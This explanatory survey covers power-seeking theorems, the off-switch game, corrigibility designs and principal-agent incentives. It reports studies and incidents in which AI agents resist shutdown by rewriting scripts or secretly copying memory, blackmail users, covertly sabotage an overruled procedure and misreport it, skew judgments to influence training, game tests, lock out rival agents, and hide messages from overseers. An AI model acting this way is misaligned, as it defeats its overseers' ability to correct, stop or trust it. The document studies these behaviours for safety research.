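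"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from there. The paper measures this by averaging the best result the agent could get over many possible reward functions, leaving out the reward for the starting state. If rewards are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can move to either of two others and stay there has a power of 2/3.

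The proof relies on a symmetry. Suppose going right leads to a region that contains a copy of everything the agent could do after going left, plus something extra. For any reward function that makes left better, swapping the rewards of the left region with those of its copy on the right gives a reward function that makes right better. Every arrangement of the rewards that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, so right is better for at least as many arrangements as left, which is what "most" means in the theorem.

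Models of this kind usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave. Turner and colleagues show that for most reward functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward does best by avoiding such a state. In Pac-Man, for instance, running straight into a ghost is a bad move under most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states, even though few of these resemble the real scoring.

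The result depends on these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can observe which one it is in.
- The agent follows an optimal policy for its reward function.
- The environment has the required symmetry.
- "Most" gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that agents in real tasks rarely observe their whole environment and that trained policies are rarely optimal, but they expect their main conclusions to carry over. They also conjecture that far-sighted agents would gather resources to the detriment of everyone else.

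### Training is not a lottery

Developers don't choose reward functions at random. If training makes it 90% likely that the agent in the contract example values A most, there is only a 10% chance that waiting is best, even though it is best under 18 of the 24 assignments.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that an agent isn't likely to take an action just because most arrangements of its values would favour it. He gives the example of choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most ways of assigning his values to the options favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one.

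The count also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent might count sheep forever. The theorem then implies that most reward functions favour going to Dreamland. In the contract example, if signing let the agent choose among four slightly different versions of A, waiting would be best only three times in seven. A defender can reply that a sensible agent would value all the versions about equally. That seems right, but it means that the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

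The best reply is that developers may try to design a good reward and fail. Turner and colleagues point out that it may be hard to specify a reward that doesn't favour seeking power. Thorstad recounts two cases of training going wrong. An agent rewarded for minimising the number of visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head, and an agent trained to open chests with keys came to collect keys instead. He thinks we can learn little from such simple systems about language models, which understand instructions much better. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused. But this is weak evidence, because a model's stated preferences can be a poor guide to its behaviour in a task.

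Training can also make agents more likely to seek the same means than they would be if their goals were drawn at random. For example, if a company rewards an agent for finishing long tasks despite obstacles, the agent may become unusually good at getting around obstacles, including people who are in its way.

### Goals with deadlines, limits and costs

An agent that must deliver a report by noon gains nothing from a server that arrives at one o'clock. In the model of Turner and colleagues, an agent that cares only about its next reward has no tendency to prefer the larger region, if every state's reward is drawn from the same distribution. The argument for survival and resources therefore applies mainly to agents whose goals extend some way into the future.

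Limiting an agent's goal may not stop it from seeking more resources. Bostrom considers an agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still use more resources to keep checking that there are 32. Suppose success is worth 1 and the agent is 99% sure of it. A check that makes it 99.9% sure is worth 0.009, and no later check can be worth more than 0.001. If there is no penalty for checking, the agent never has a reason to stop. With a penalty of 0.002 per check, it stops after one. So the limit on the goal has to come with some penalty for using resources.

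Costs also weaken the tendency to keep options open. If waiting costs 0.1 in the contract example, it is best about 65% of the time instead of 75%. If it costs 0.25, it is best only about 50% of the time, so the tendency disappears. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow notes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values his time more than the wealth. An agent that wants to bring someone milk as soon as possible would only delay the milk by hoarding resources.

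Thorstad separates the claim that power would be useful to many agents from the claim that they would pursue it. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it and almost nobody tries to rule the world. The argument that AI will take control from humanity depends on the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to that extreme.

Some defenders answer that seeking power would have only minor downsides for a superintelligent agent. Gallow objects that a downside is whatever the agent doesn't want, so this answer assumes something about the agent's goals. He is right about downsides such as breaking a promise, which matter only to an agent that cares about promises. He is less convincing about time and computing power, since a more capable agent would need less of both to get the same result.

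### How much of the claim survives

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random. He finds that such an agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance and acts that give it more choices later. It is also often more likely to keep its desires than to change them. For example, suppose that an agent that keeps its desires can later choose a or b, while one that changes them will certainly choose a. If the agent may also care about whether it changed, there are three possible results, each with a random value. Two of them are available only if the agent keeps its desires, and the better of those two beats the third two times in three, so the agent usually does better to keep its desires.

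But he finds no general tendency towards survival or gaining resources. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which kills it one time in six and otherwise gives it the same choice again. An agent with random desires is more likely to prefer roulette, because playing leads to more choices. Keeping options open can therefore make an agent less likely to survive.

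Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original claim. He proves that if one position gives an agent every prospect that another does and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position improves what the agent can achieve in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it.

Suppose there are three outcomes, worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to the agent. With its present computers, it has a 0.5 probability of bringing about the outcome it chooses and a 0.25 probability of getting each of the others. More computers would raise the first probability to 0.8 and lower the other two to 0.1 each. Its expected payoff would then rise from 0.625 to 0.85, whichever outcome it values most. It would accept about a 26% risk of the worst outcome to get the computers. Survival fits the pattern too, because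 an agent that is still running can usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had been destroyed.

Gallow and Tarsney disagree largely about whether the agent cares how it reaches an outcome. The proof requires that any prospect available from the weaker position also be available from the stronger one. Gallow allows an agent to treat "cured the disease" and "cured the disease after stealing the computers" as different outcomes with unrelated values, in which case having more computers offers no general advantage. His description is probably better for an agent that has learned to avoid certain methods, and Tarsney's for one trained purely on results.

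Tarsney also limits his conclusion because most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so we often can't say which option gives more power without knowing the agent's goals. The prediction is firmer for an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Not every argument about shutdown implies that agents will try to survive. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try either to prevent or to cause the pressing of a shutdown button.

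### Adding a rival

So far, gaining resources has been a choice like crossing a river. It becomes a game when someone else needs the same resource.

Suppose agents A and B each have a job to finish on a server that has time for only one job. Finishing gives either agent a payoff of 10. If they leave each other alone, each has an even chance of getting the server. If only one tries to lock the other out, its chance rises to 90%. If both try, the chances are even again. Trying reduces an agent's payoff by 1.

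| | B leaves A alone | B tries to lock A out |
|---|---|---|
| **A leaves B alone** | 5, 5 | 1, 8 |
| **A tries to lock B out** | 8, 1 | 4, 4 |

Locking the other out is a dominant strategy for both agents, but when both do it, each gets 4 instead of the 5 it would get if neither did, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Nothing in the payoffs involves hostility. The reasoning also doesn't depend on what the jobs are, so it applies equally to an agent curing a disease and one sending spam.

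But the incentive to attack depends on scarcity. With a second server, both agents would finish, and an attacker would only lose 1. The incentive also depends on whether the rival is useful in other ways. If B supplies A with data worth 4 as long as A doesn't attack, A gets 9 by leaving a peaceful B alone and 8 by trying to lock it out. Gallow makes a similar point about people, who may threaten an AI's goals in some ways and help with them in others. Bostrom says that rivals of similar power complicate his argument in ways nobody fully understands.

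### Three agents and one program

In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, deliberately created a conflict of this kind. They ran three copies of the same model, each on its own virtual machine. A fourth machine held the server side of an application written in Python. They told each copy to rewrite that program in a different language, but did not tell it that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and the researchers did 120 runs with each model they tested.

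The agents consistently fought over the program. They cut off one another's access, repeatedly shut down one another's programs and disguised their own work as a rival's or as something harmless. Every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose.

Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by how they ended: one agent won by force, locking the others out; all but one gave up; every agent agreed to a truce; or the run was never settled. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models were settled within two hours.

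More capable models weren't simply more peaceful, since the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to a performance contest between their programming languages. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers then gave up the program, so the truce meant abandoning their users' instructions.

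These agents had different goals and adopted the same means, as we would expect from the table. Their task was limited and their run lasted only four hours, so giving an agent a modest goal doesn't guarantee that it will behave modestly. But copies of one model often act alike whatever the incentives. In another experiment in the same article, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their code exactly the same name. These agents' behaviour is therefore weaker evidence that agents of different designs would converge. The record of Mythos 5 also shows that agents can have an incentive to disable a rival and still settle, and agents in a separate pricing experiment colluded almost at once.

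### Agents that work against their instructions

Anthropic studies "agentic misalignment" by looking for conflict between an agent and the people it works for. Its 2025 study put models from several developers into invented situations, and in some of them a model blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) followed up with new simulated workplaces. An AI auditor played the other characters, and a separate model classified what happened in 20 runs per tested model.

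In one scenario, the agent worked at an AI laboratory that was about to remove part of a model's capacity for introspection. The agent had objected and been overruled. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid its actions in 11 of them. In one of those 11, it made the procedure ineffective, reported success and admitted the change only when asked directly. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once. The other ten models never did in 200 runs, though most of them sometimes interfered openly.

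The closest match to Omohundro's claim about guarding goals comes from a test of models as judges. Lynch and colleagues showed them transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had complied, so the right answer was always no. When told that developers would use "non-compliant" transcripts to train the refusals away, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong answer 74.4% of the time. When told that developers would use the "compliant" transcripts instead, it gave the wrong answer 3.3% of the time.

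Only the stated consequence had changed, so the judge was probably trying to influence the training. It is less clear whether the judge was protecting its own goals. In some of its written reasoning it treated the future models as itself, and in some it objected more generally to making any AI obey harmful requests. Opus 4.8 still answered wrongly 16.7% of the time when it had the option to decline. Models from other developers were wrong in 1% to 14% of cases under the original warning, but the researchers had picked transcripts about values that Claude models tend to hold.

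Another example involved self-preservation. Gemini, playing an agent instructed to accept shutdown gracefully, copied its memory to a public site. When its operator told it to remove the copy, it made a secret one. The four main case studies don't centre on gaining resources, and one of them involves no independent goal at all. It shows that an agent can do serious harm just by going along with its user. In it, a company founder asks an agent to help hide a payment to himself, and DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs.

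The main dispute is over how contrived these scenarios are. Their designers gave the agent a grievance, closed off its legitimate options and left an opportunity for sabotage, a combination that may be rare in real workplaces. Lynch and colleagues concede much of this. They searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, and they warn that 20 runs are too few to rank models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's output also included remarks that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 laboratory runs.

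An artificial setting doesn't necessarily exaggerate the problem, though. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. At least one related incident has also happened outside the laboratory. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The simulations are good evidence that current models can act this way, but we can't use their percentages to estimate how often agents do so in ordinary use.

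## When would an AI agent let a person switch it off?

Most goals give an agent a reason to keep running, so an agent that can block its off switch may do so even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that an agent would rather leave the switch alone if it wants what the person wants, is unsure what that is, and expects the person to choose well.

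Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) proposed that such an agent should let its programmers switch it off and should not deceive or manipulate them. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and ensure that any new agents it builds are corrigible. Most of the formal work starts with the off switch because it is the simplest case.

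### The off-switch game

The players are a human and a robot, and the robot moves first. Suppose it is considering moving a company's customer records to a new system. It has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the human
- propose the action and wait, after which the human either allows it or switches the robot off
- switch itself off.

Both players get the same payoff, which is the action's value to the human if it goes ahead and 0 if the robot is off. The human knows this value but the robot doesn't. The robot thinks the move is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, because it might destroy records the company needs. Its expected payoffs are:

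- acting: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting for a human who never makes mistakes: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The robot waits, even though it expects the action to be good, because the human will stop the action exactly when it would do harm.

If lightning switched off a waiting robot at random one time in five, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, which is less than acting. The faultless human also switches the robot off one time in five, but her decision depends on what the action is worth. The robot defers to her because it treats being switched off as evidence that it was about to make a mistake.

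Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20, or 8 − 12e. If she errs one time in ten, waiting is worth 6.8 and the robot still defers. If she errs one time in three, waiting is worth 4, the same as acting. If she errs more often, the robot acts without asking.

Suppose a robot is sure an action is worth 10, and the human has a probability e of wrongly stopping it. The robot expects 10 by acting and 10(1 − e) by waiting for her decision. It has no reason to bypass her if she never makes mistakes, but it will bypass her if there is any chance that she will. Sometimes we want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the toddler shouldn't be able to switch the car off. But a robot that is mistakenly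 sure its action is good would bypass the human for the same reason.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options. This holds for much the same reason that free information can't hurt someone who uses it well. If the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, waiting is strictly better. Compared with acting, waiting avoids the expected harm, which is 0.2 × 20 = 4 in the example. Compared with switching off, it keeps the expected benefit, which is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is the smaller of these amounts, and neither can be negative.

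The result rests on several assumptions:

- The robot's payoff is exactly the human's payoff.
- The robot is really uncertain, and its beliefs about the possible payoffs are sound.
- The human knows what the action is worth and chooses fairly well.
- Asking costs nothing.
- There is only one decision, and the human's answer is the robot's only source of further information.

If the robot could learn about the action in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

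Designers also can't get a useful robot just by making it as uncertain as possible. Such a robot would wait for the human but would be bad at choosing actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches its evidence, and that extra uncertainty reduces the robot's value more when it has more actions to choose from.

The off-switch game is a small example of an assistance game, formerly called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). In an assistance game, a person and an AI system share a payoff that only the person knows, and the system learns about it by watching and interacting with the person. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, list three principles behind these games: the system's only objective is to satisfy human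 preferences, it starts out unsure what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

The same system both learns and acts, unlike in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. It can therefore ask a question when the answer would change what it does, and the person can act in ways that teach it. The system and the person have identical interests, so any failure must come from what they know, what they believe or how well they choose.

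### A robot that is wrong about what it might be wrong about

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the robot's deference depends on its designers getting its beliefs right. Suppose a programmer drops a minus sign, so the robot values destroying the records at +20 instead of −20. It calculates that acting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12. Since both outcomes look good to it, it believes the human could never be right to stop it. If it thinks she errs one time in a hundred, waiting is worth only 11.88, so it acts without waiting.

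In Carey's example, one robot in ten has a sign error of this kind, and the error leads to a loss of 50 in half of those cases. The average loss is 2.5, and the human can gain at most 2 from any run, so she would do better without the robot, whatever orders she gives. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores it. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the button, the human can get an expected payoff of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid situations in which she can use the button, it does, and her expected payoff is negative again.

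Carey argues that a shutdown button is meant to work when everything else has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the robot having a flawless model of human values. He prefers a design that needs only one small, verified module to be correct.

Soares and colleagues had already raised a similar problem. They imagine an AI system that must maximise people's internal satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. The system would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist being switched off by people who wanted it to stop drugging them. Its programmers gave it the wrong goal, and it is uncertain only about how to achieve that goal.

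A robot can also lose its uncertainty by learning everything it can about a person. It is then close to the robot in the example that was sure its action was good. That may be fine if it has learned the right things. In a discussion of Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022), Gleave describes a robot that is wrongly convinced you love vanilla ice cream. If you beg it for chocolate, it may conclude that you have a bias against admitting your real preference.

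Gleave also points out that any method can fail if someone implements it badly. One remedy is to have the robot consider a wide range of models of what people value. This should help with errors the designers anticipated. But Carey is right that no robot can reason over every possible set of values, and an off switch is much less useful if it works only for anticipated errors.

### Mistakes, repeated decisions and the cost of asking

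The human in the example was equally likely to err in either direction, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) works out the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. Suppose the human stops a good action with probability f and allows a bad one with probability g. In the example, waiting is then worth 8(1 − f) − 4g, which is more than acting if 2f + g is less than 1. An increase in f therefore lowers the value of waiting twice as much as an equal increase in g. If the human approves everything, waiting is worth 4, the same as acting, so the robot loses nothing by asking her. If she catches every bad action but stops more than half of the good ones, the robot has a reason to bypass her.

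Benavoli and colleagues criticise this model for treating a mistaken human as someone trying to minimise her own payoff. They also note that the robot never learns from her preferences. In their version, the human sends the robot information about her preferences, and the robot uses it to estimate her payoffs before choosing. They prove that if she chooses imperfectly, the robot will stay under her supervision only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about her payoffs instead of relying on a single best guess.

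They also find that a reasonable person can look mistaken when she can't compare two options. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better. Someone who can't compare the answers still has to pick one, and may pick the other next time. A robot that assumes people can rank everything would take the change as a mistake and have less reason to defer to her.

Freedman and Gleave relax the assumption that there is only one decision. Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two actions, one worth −1 each time and the other worth 1, but doesn't know which is which. It proposes the bad one and the human tells it to shut down. The robot learns from this that the action is bad, but it could earn up to 99 over the remaining rounds by staying on and proposing the other one, so it ignores the order.

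Their fix is to give the human a third answer, "wait", which tells the robot to drop the proposal but stay on. If a rational human still chooses "off", the robot can conclude that no other action it could take is worth staying on for.

This depends on the human being able to judge the robot's proposals, and people are bad at evaluating long, complicated plans. The robot could propose one small step at a time, but then it would ask far more questions. In the records example, with a human who errs one time in ten, the robot asks only if a question reduces the payoff by less than 2.8. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut down before picking up each mug, which would be safe but practically useless.

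They suggest that we may prefer an agent that acts without asking when it is reasonably sure but still stops when someone tells it to. The original game doesn't separate asking first from obeying an order to stop, since a robot that acts without asking also can't be switched off. In practice, an agent can always stop when told to even if it rarely asks first, and stopping when told to matters more for safety.

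### When the agent knows something the person doesn't

The human in the original game knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that the robot may bypass even a perfectly rational human.

In their File Deletion Game, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that is equally likely to be written for the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code gives both of them these payoffs, and not running it gives 0:

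| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. On version 1.0, the person expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from running the code, so she refuses and the payoff is 0. On version 2.0, she expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. The average payoff is 1.

The best plan is for the assistant to run old code immediately and ask only about new code. Old code is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. With new code, the person refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, for an average of 2.5. The whole plan is worth 7/4. It works partly because a person who knows the plan can tell from being asked that the code is new.

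The assistant can fix this by telling her which code it has. She can then run the code only when it matches her system, which raises the average to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can pass on everything it observes never needs to bypass a rational human. But if the assistant can send only a limited number of messages, allowing it one more can make it defer less.

Giving the human more information can have the same effect. In a variant of the game, there are three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

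| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | 3 |
| **Version 2.0** | 3 | 3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best by always asking. She agrees on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, and the average payoff is 1. Running type A without asking would gain 1 on version 1.0 but lose 2 on version 1.1, so asking is better.

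Suppose she can now see the whole number. If the assistant always asks, she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 1.1, where the code is worth 0.5 on average. Type A now runs on version 1.1 even when the assistant asks, so running it without asking adds the gain on version 1.0 and no new loss. The best plan is to ask only about type B, which raises the average from 1 to 4/3.

The person is better off in every one of these cases, so less deference isn't always a bad sign. But that is true only because she and the assistant share a payoff. If the assistant's values were slightly wrong, its habit of acting alone on private information would give her fewer chances to notice the error.

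### Designing an agent that doesn't mind the switch

Another approach is to design the agent's preferences so that it has no reason to interfere with the switch, even if it is wrong about everything else. One such design is indifference. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduces it with the example of an AI system wired to explosives, with a guard's finger on the detonator. The threat doesn't ensure good behaviour, because the system can try to take control of the detonator or the guard. Armstrong instead proposed making the system indifferent to whether the explosives detonate.

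Soares and colleagues show why this takes careful tuning. Suppose an agent's work is worth 10 to it if nobody presses its shutdown button, and it gets a reward of c for shutting down if somebody does. It expects a press with probability 0.5. By hiding a fault it can lower this probability to 0.1, and by alarming its programmers it can raise it to 0.9. Either would reduce the value of its work by 1. Its expected payoffs are:

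- leaving the button alone: 5 + 0.5c
- hiding the fault: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c
- alarming the programmers: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c = 0.9 + 0.9c.

If c is below 7.75, the agent hides the fault. If c is above 10.25, it alarms the programmers, perhaps by doing deliberate harm. If c is 10, the agent values shutting down as much as carrying on, so it doesn't interfere with the button.

A small gain can upset this balance. Carey points out that the agent might find another use for the button's parts or the computing power it uses. If dismantling the button raised the value of the agent's work from 10 to 10.1, the agent would do it. An indifferent agent also has no reason to put a button in the agents it builds.

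Soares and colleagues argue that adding a penalty for tampering isn't a good solution either, because the agent would still have a reason to look for methods the penalty doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to a refrigerating element added to a toaster that burns bread.

Goldstein and Robinson defend the opposite design in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024). Their agent's final goal is to be shut down, so if it escapes human control it should switch itself off instead of doing harm. It might behave badly to make people press the button, as the agent above does when c is too high, but they argue that this problem is less serious than it looks.

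Thornley's theorems explain why the difficulty keeps returning. They assume, among other things, that the agent has transitive preferences, plans by backward induction, and cares about the results of tampering with the shutdown button but not about the tampering itself. Such an agent will try to cause or prevent a button press, depending on which it prefers, and an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference.

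Thornley and colleagues have proposed agents that rank two possible histories only if they are the same length. Such an agent prefers writing two reports by Friday to writing one by Friday, but it has no preference between being switched off on Friday and on Monday. This differs from indifference because a bonus of 0.1 is enough to sway an indifferent agent but doesn't settle a choice between options that an agent can't rank. Since the agent can't rank every pair of options, it violates completeness, and the designer still has to specify how it chooses when it has no preference.

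Benavoli and colleagues give up continuity instead. If an agent loses 1,000 for evading a shutdown order, a task worth 1,001 is enough to make it disobey, and no finite penalty prevents this for every task. Their agent ranks its options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties, so no task can outweigh an order. Such an agent may, however, give up any amount of useful work to make disobedience even slightly less likely. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* extends the idea to five ranked objectives, with deference at the top and the task at the bottom, and proves guarantees for settings in which the human can't see everything.

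*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) suggests that ordinary obedience may be simpler than this. Thorstad's dog prefers to eat the revolting things it finds on walks, but drops them when asked. An agent could prefer to carry on unless someone asks it to stop. That would explain why it obeys a request, but it might also learn to avoid being asked, as a dog might learn to eat where its owner can't see.

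Thorstad also argues that the technical solutions make agents perform much worse. But *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) describes a way to make nearly any goal corrigible without losing performance. The method uses predictions of the reward the agent would get if it could prevent changes to its goal without losing any reward by doing so.

### What language models do when told to stop

A designer can write these preferences into a mathematical model, but a language model's preferences come from its training, so developers have to test how it behaves. Thorstad calls an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues the most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance so far. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, the model received a message that its next use of the command would run a script to shut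 it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still went on to answer later problems, for example by rewriting the script.

OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the most capable of the thirteen models, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over the current task, and 2% of the time when told that it took priority over "literally any other instruction".

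Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that the models were confused about what the user wanted, because they had a task to finish and little reason to think the user would prefer them to stop. When the researchers told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, which was to keep asking for the next problem, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers told the models that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system.

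That second result is strong evidence that the models were not simply trying to survive, since that should have made them resist more. It fits the off-switch game quite well. A robot that is sure its user wants every problem solved sees a shutdown as an obstacle, but it has a reason to stop once it learns that the user wants the shutdown.

Confusion is a less convincing explanation for Grok 4, which often resisted even after the researchers had clarified the order. It also doesn't easily explain why most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which Benavoli and colleagues report as another of the researchers' findings. Developers use the system prompt for standing instructions, which should usually take precedence over a user's.

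Thorstad adds that this was one study of one harmless task, and that most of the trouble came from one model. He is right that it is weak evidence about whether a future system would resist shutdown to cause a catastrophe. But an agent that misreads a shutdown order is a problem for its operator, whatever the reason. And unclear wording can't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly copied its memory in Anthropic's simulations.

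### Several agents and one switch

An agent that would defer to a person when working alone may not do so in a group. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) describes two agents that each control an advertising campaign for the same firm. Each can launch its campaign, scrap it or ask the marketing manager. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, so the result is worth 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's.

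Each agent believes that its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and the other's is worth −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The manager knows the true values but sometimes makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. If the other campaign isn't running, an agent expects 0.49 from asking and 0.48 from launching, so it asks. If both campaigns are possible, the expected payoffs are as follows, with agent 1's first:

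| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **Agent 1 asks** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

Agent 1 does better by launching, whether agent 2 launches or asks. Agent 2 would ask if agent 1 asked, but since agent 1 launches, agent 2 launches too. This is the only equilibrium in pure strategies, although both agents expect a better result if they both ask. Each agent expects the other's campaign to lose money. If it asks, the manager might run only that campaign, but launching its own campaign prevents this.

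Agrawal and colleagues prove that deference does carry over to the group if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. The other agent's contribution is then the same whether this one acts or asks, so it doesn't affect the choice. But small departures from this sum can change the choice. With the same manager and uncertainty, an agent defers as long as it expects its action to be worth no more than 0.5. If it expects 0.4, and acting together adds a bonus of 0.15, the total is 0.55, so it stops deferring when the other agent acts.

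The margins in the advertising example are small, and the agents can't talk to each other before choosing. The manager's mistakes matter too. If the agents knew all the values and the manager never made a mistake, neither could gain by bypassing her.

An earlier version of *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* gives a higher-stakes example, in which two countries' AI systems respond to a threat to undersea cables. Each system gets 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act without it. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria. A system that expects the other to wait with probability p gets 2 + 4p by waiting and 3 + p by acting, so it waits only if p is more than one third. A system that would wait for approval if it were alone may therefore act without approval because it doesn't trust the other system to wait.

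Designers may be able to prevent some of these failures by shaping the agents' beliefs. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) shows that in particular cases agents will defer to the human if they have suitable beliefs about which game they are playing and how rational the human is.

Real groups of agents have also behaved worse together, though not clearly for these reasons. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July used filenames to create a hidden message board, and that at least one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. That reasoning looks more like imitation than an attempt to act before another agent could. OpenAI cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. Anderson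 cautions that OpenAI had disabled its monitoring for the tests, and that the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

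## How do rewards and checks shape what an agent does?

The robot in the off-switch game shared its human's payoff, but most people who delegate work can't count on a shared payoff. Economists call the party who wants a task done the principal and the party who does it the agent, and the agent usually has interests of its own. When the principal sees the result but not how the agent got it, economists call the problem hidden action. The principal can try to influence the agent by paying for results or by checking its work.

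Suppose a company pays a contractor to move a database. Careful work succeeds 90% of the time, careless work succeeds 60% of the time, and taking care costs him 3. If the company could watch him, it would pay 3 for care and nothing for carelessness. In the standard model, it can't watch him and can pay only for success. *Contracts with Inspections* (2024) summarises this model before adding inspections. With a bonus of b, he expects 0.9b − 3 if he takes care and 0.6b if he doesn't, so he takes care only if b is at least 10. At a bonus of 10, the company pays 9 on average for care that costs him 3. It could recover the extra 6 by charging him 6 for the job in advance, but only if he has the money and doesn't mind the risk.

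### When the reward covers half the job

Paying for results gets harder when the job has several parts and the principal can measure only some of them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

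Suppose a teacher will happily work eight hours a day without a bonus and doesn't mind how she divides them. The value of her work is the hours she spends on tested skills multiplied by the hours she spends on everything else, so neglecting either makes it worthless. If the school pays her a fixed salary and asks for four hours of each, the value is 4 × 4 = 16. If it adds even a small bonus for test scores, an hour of test practice earns her something extra and any other hour doesn't, so she spends all her time on test practice. Even if the bonus persuades her to work ten hours instead of eight, the value of her work falls to 10 × 0 = 0.

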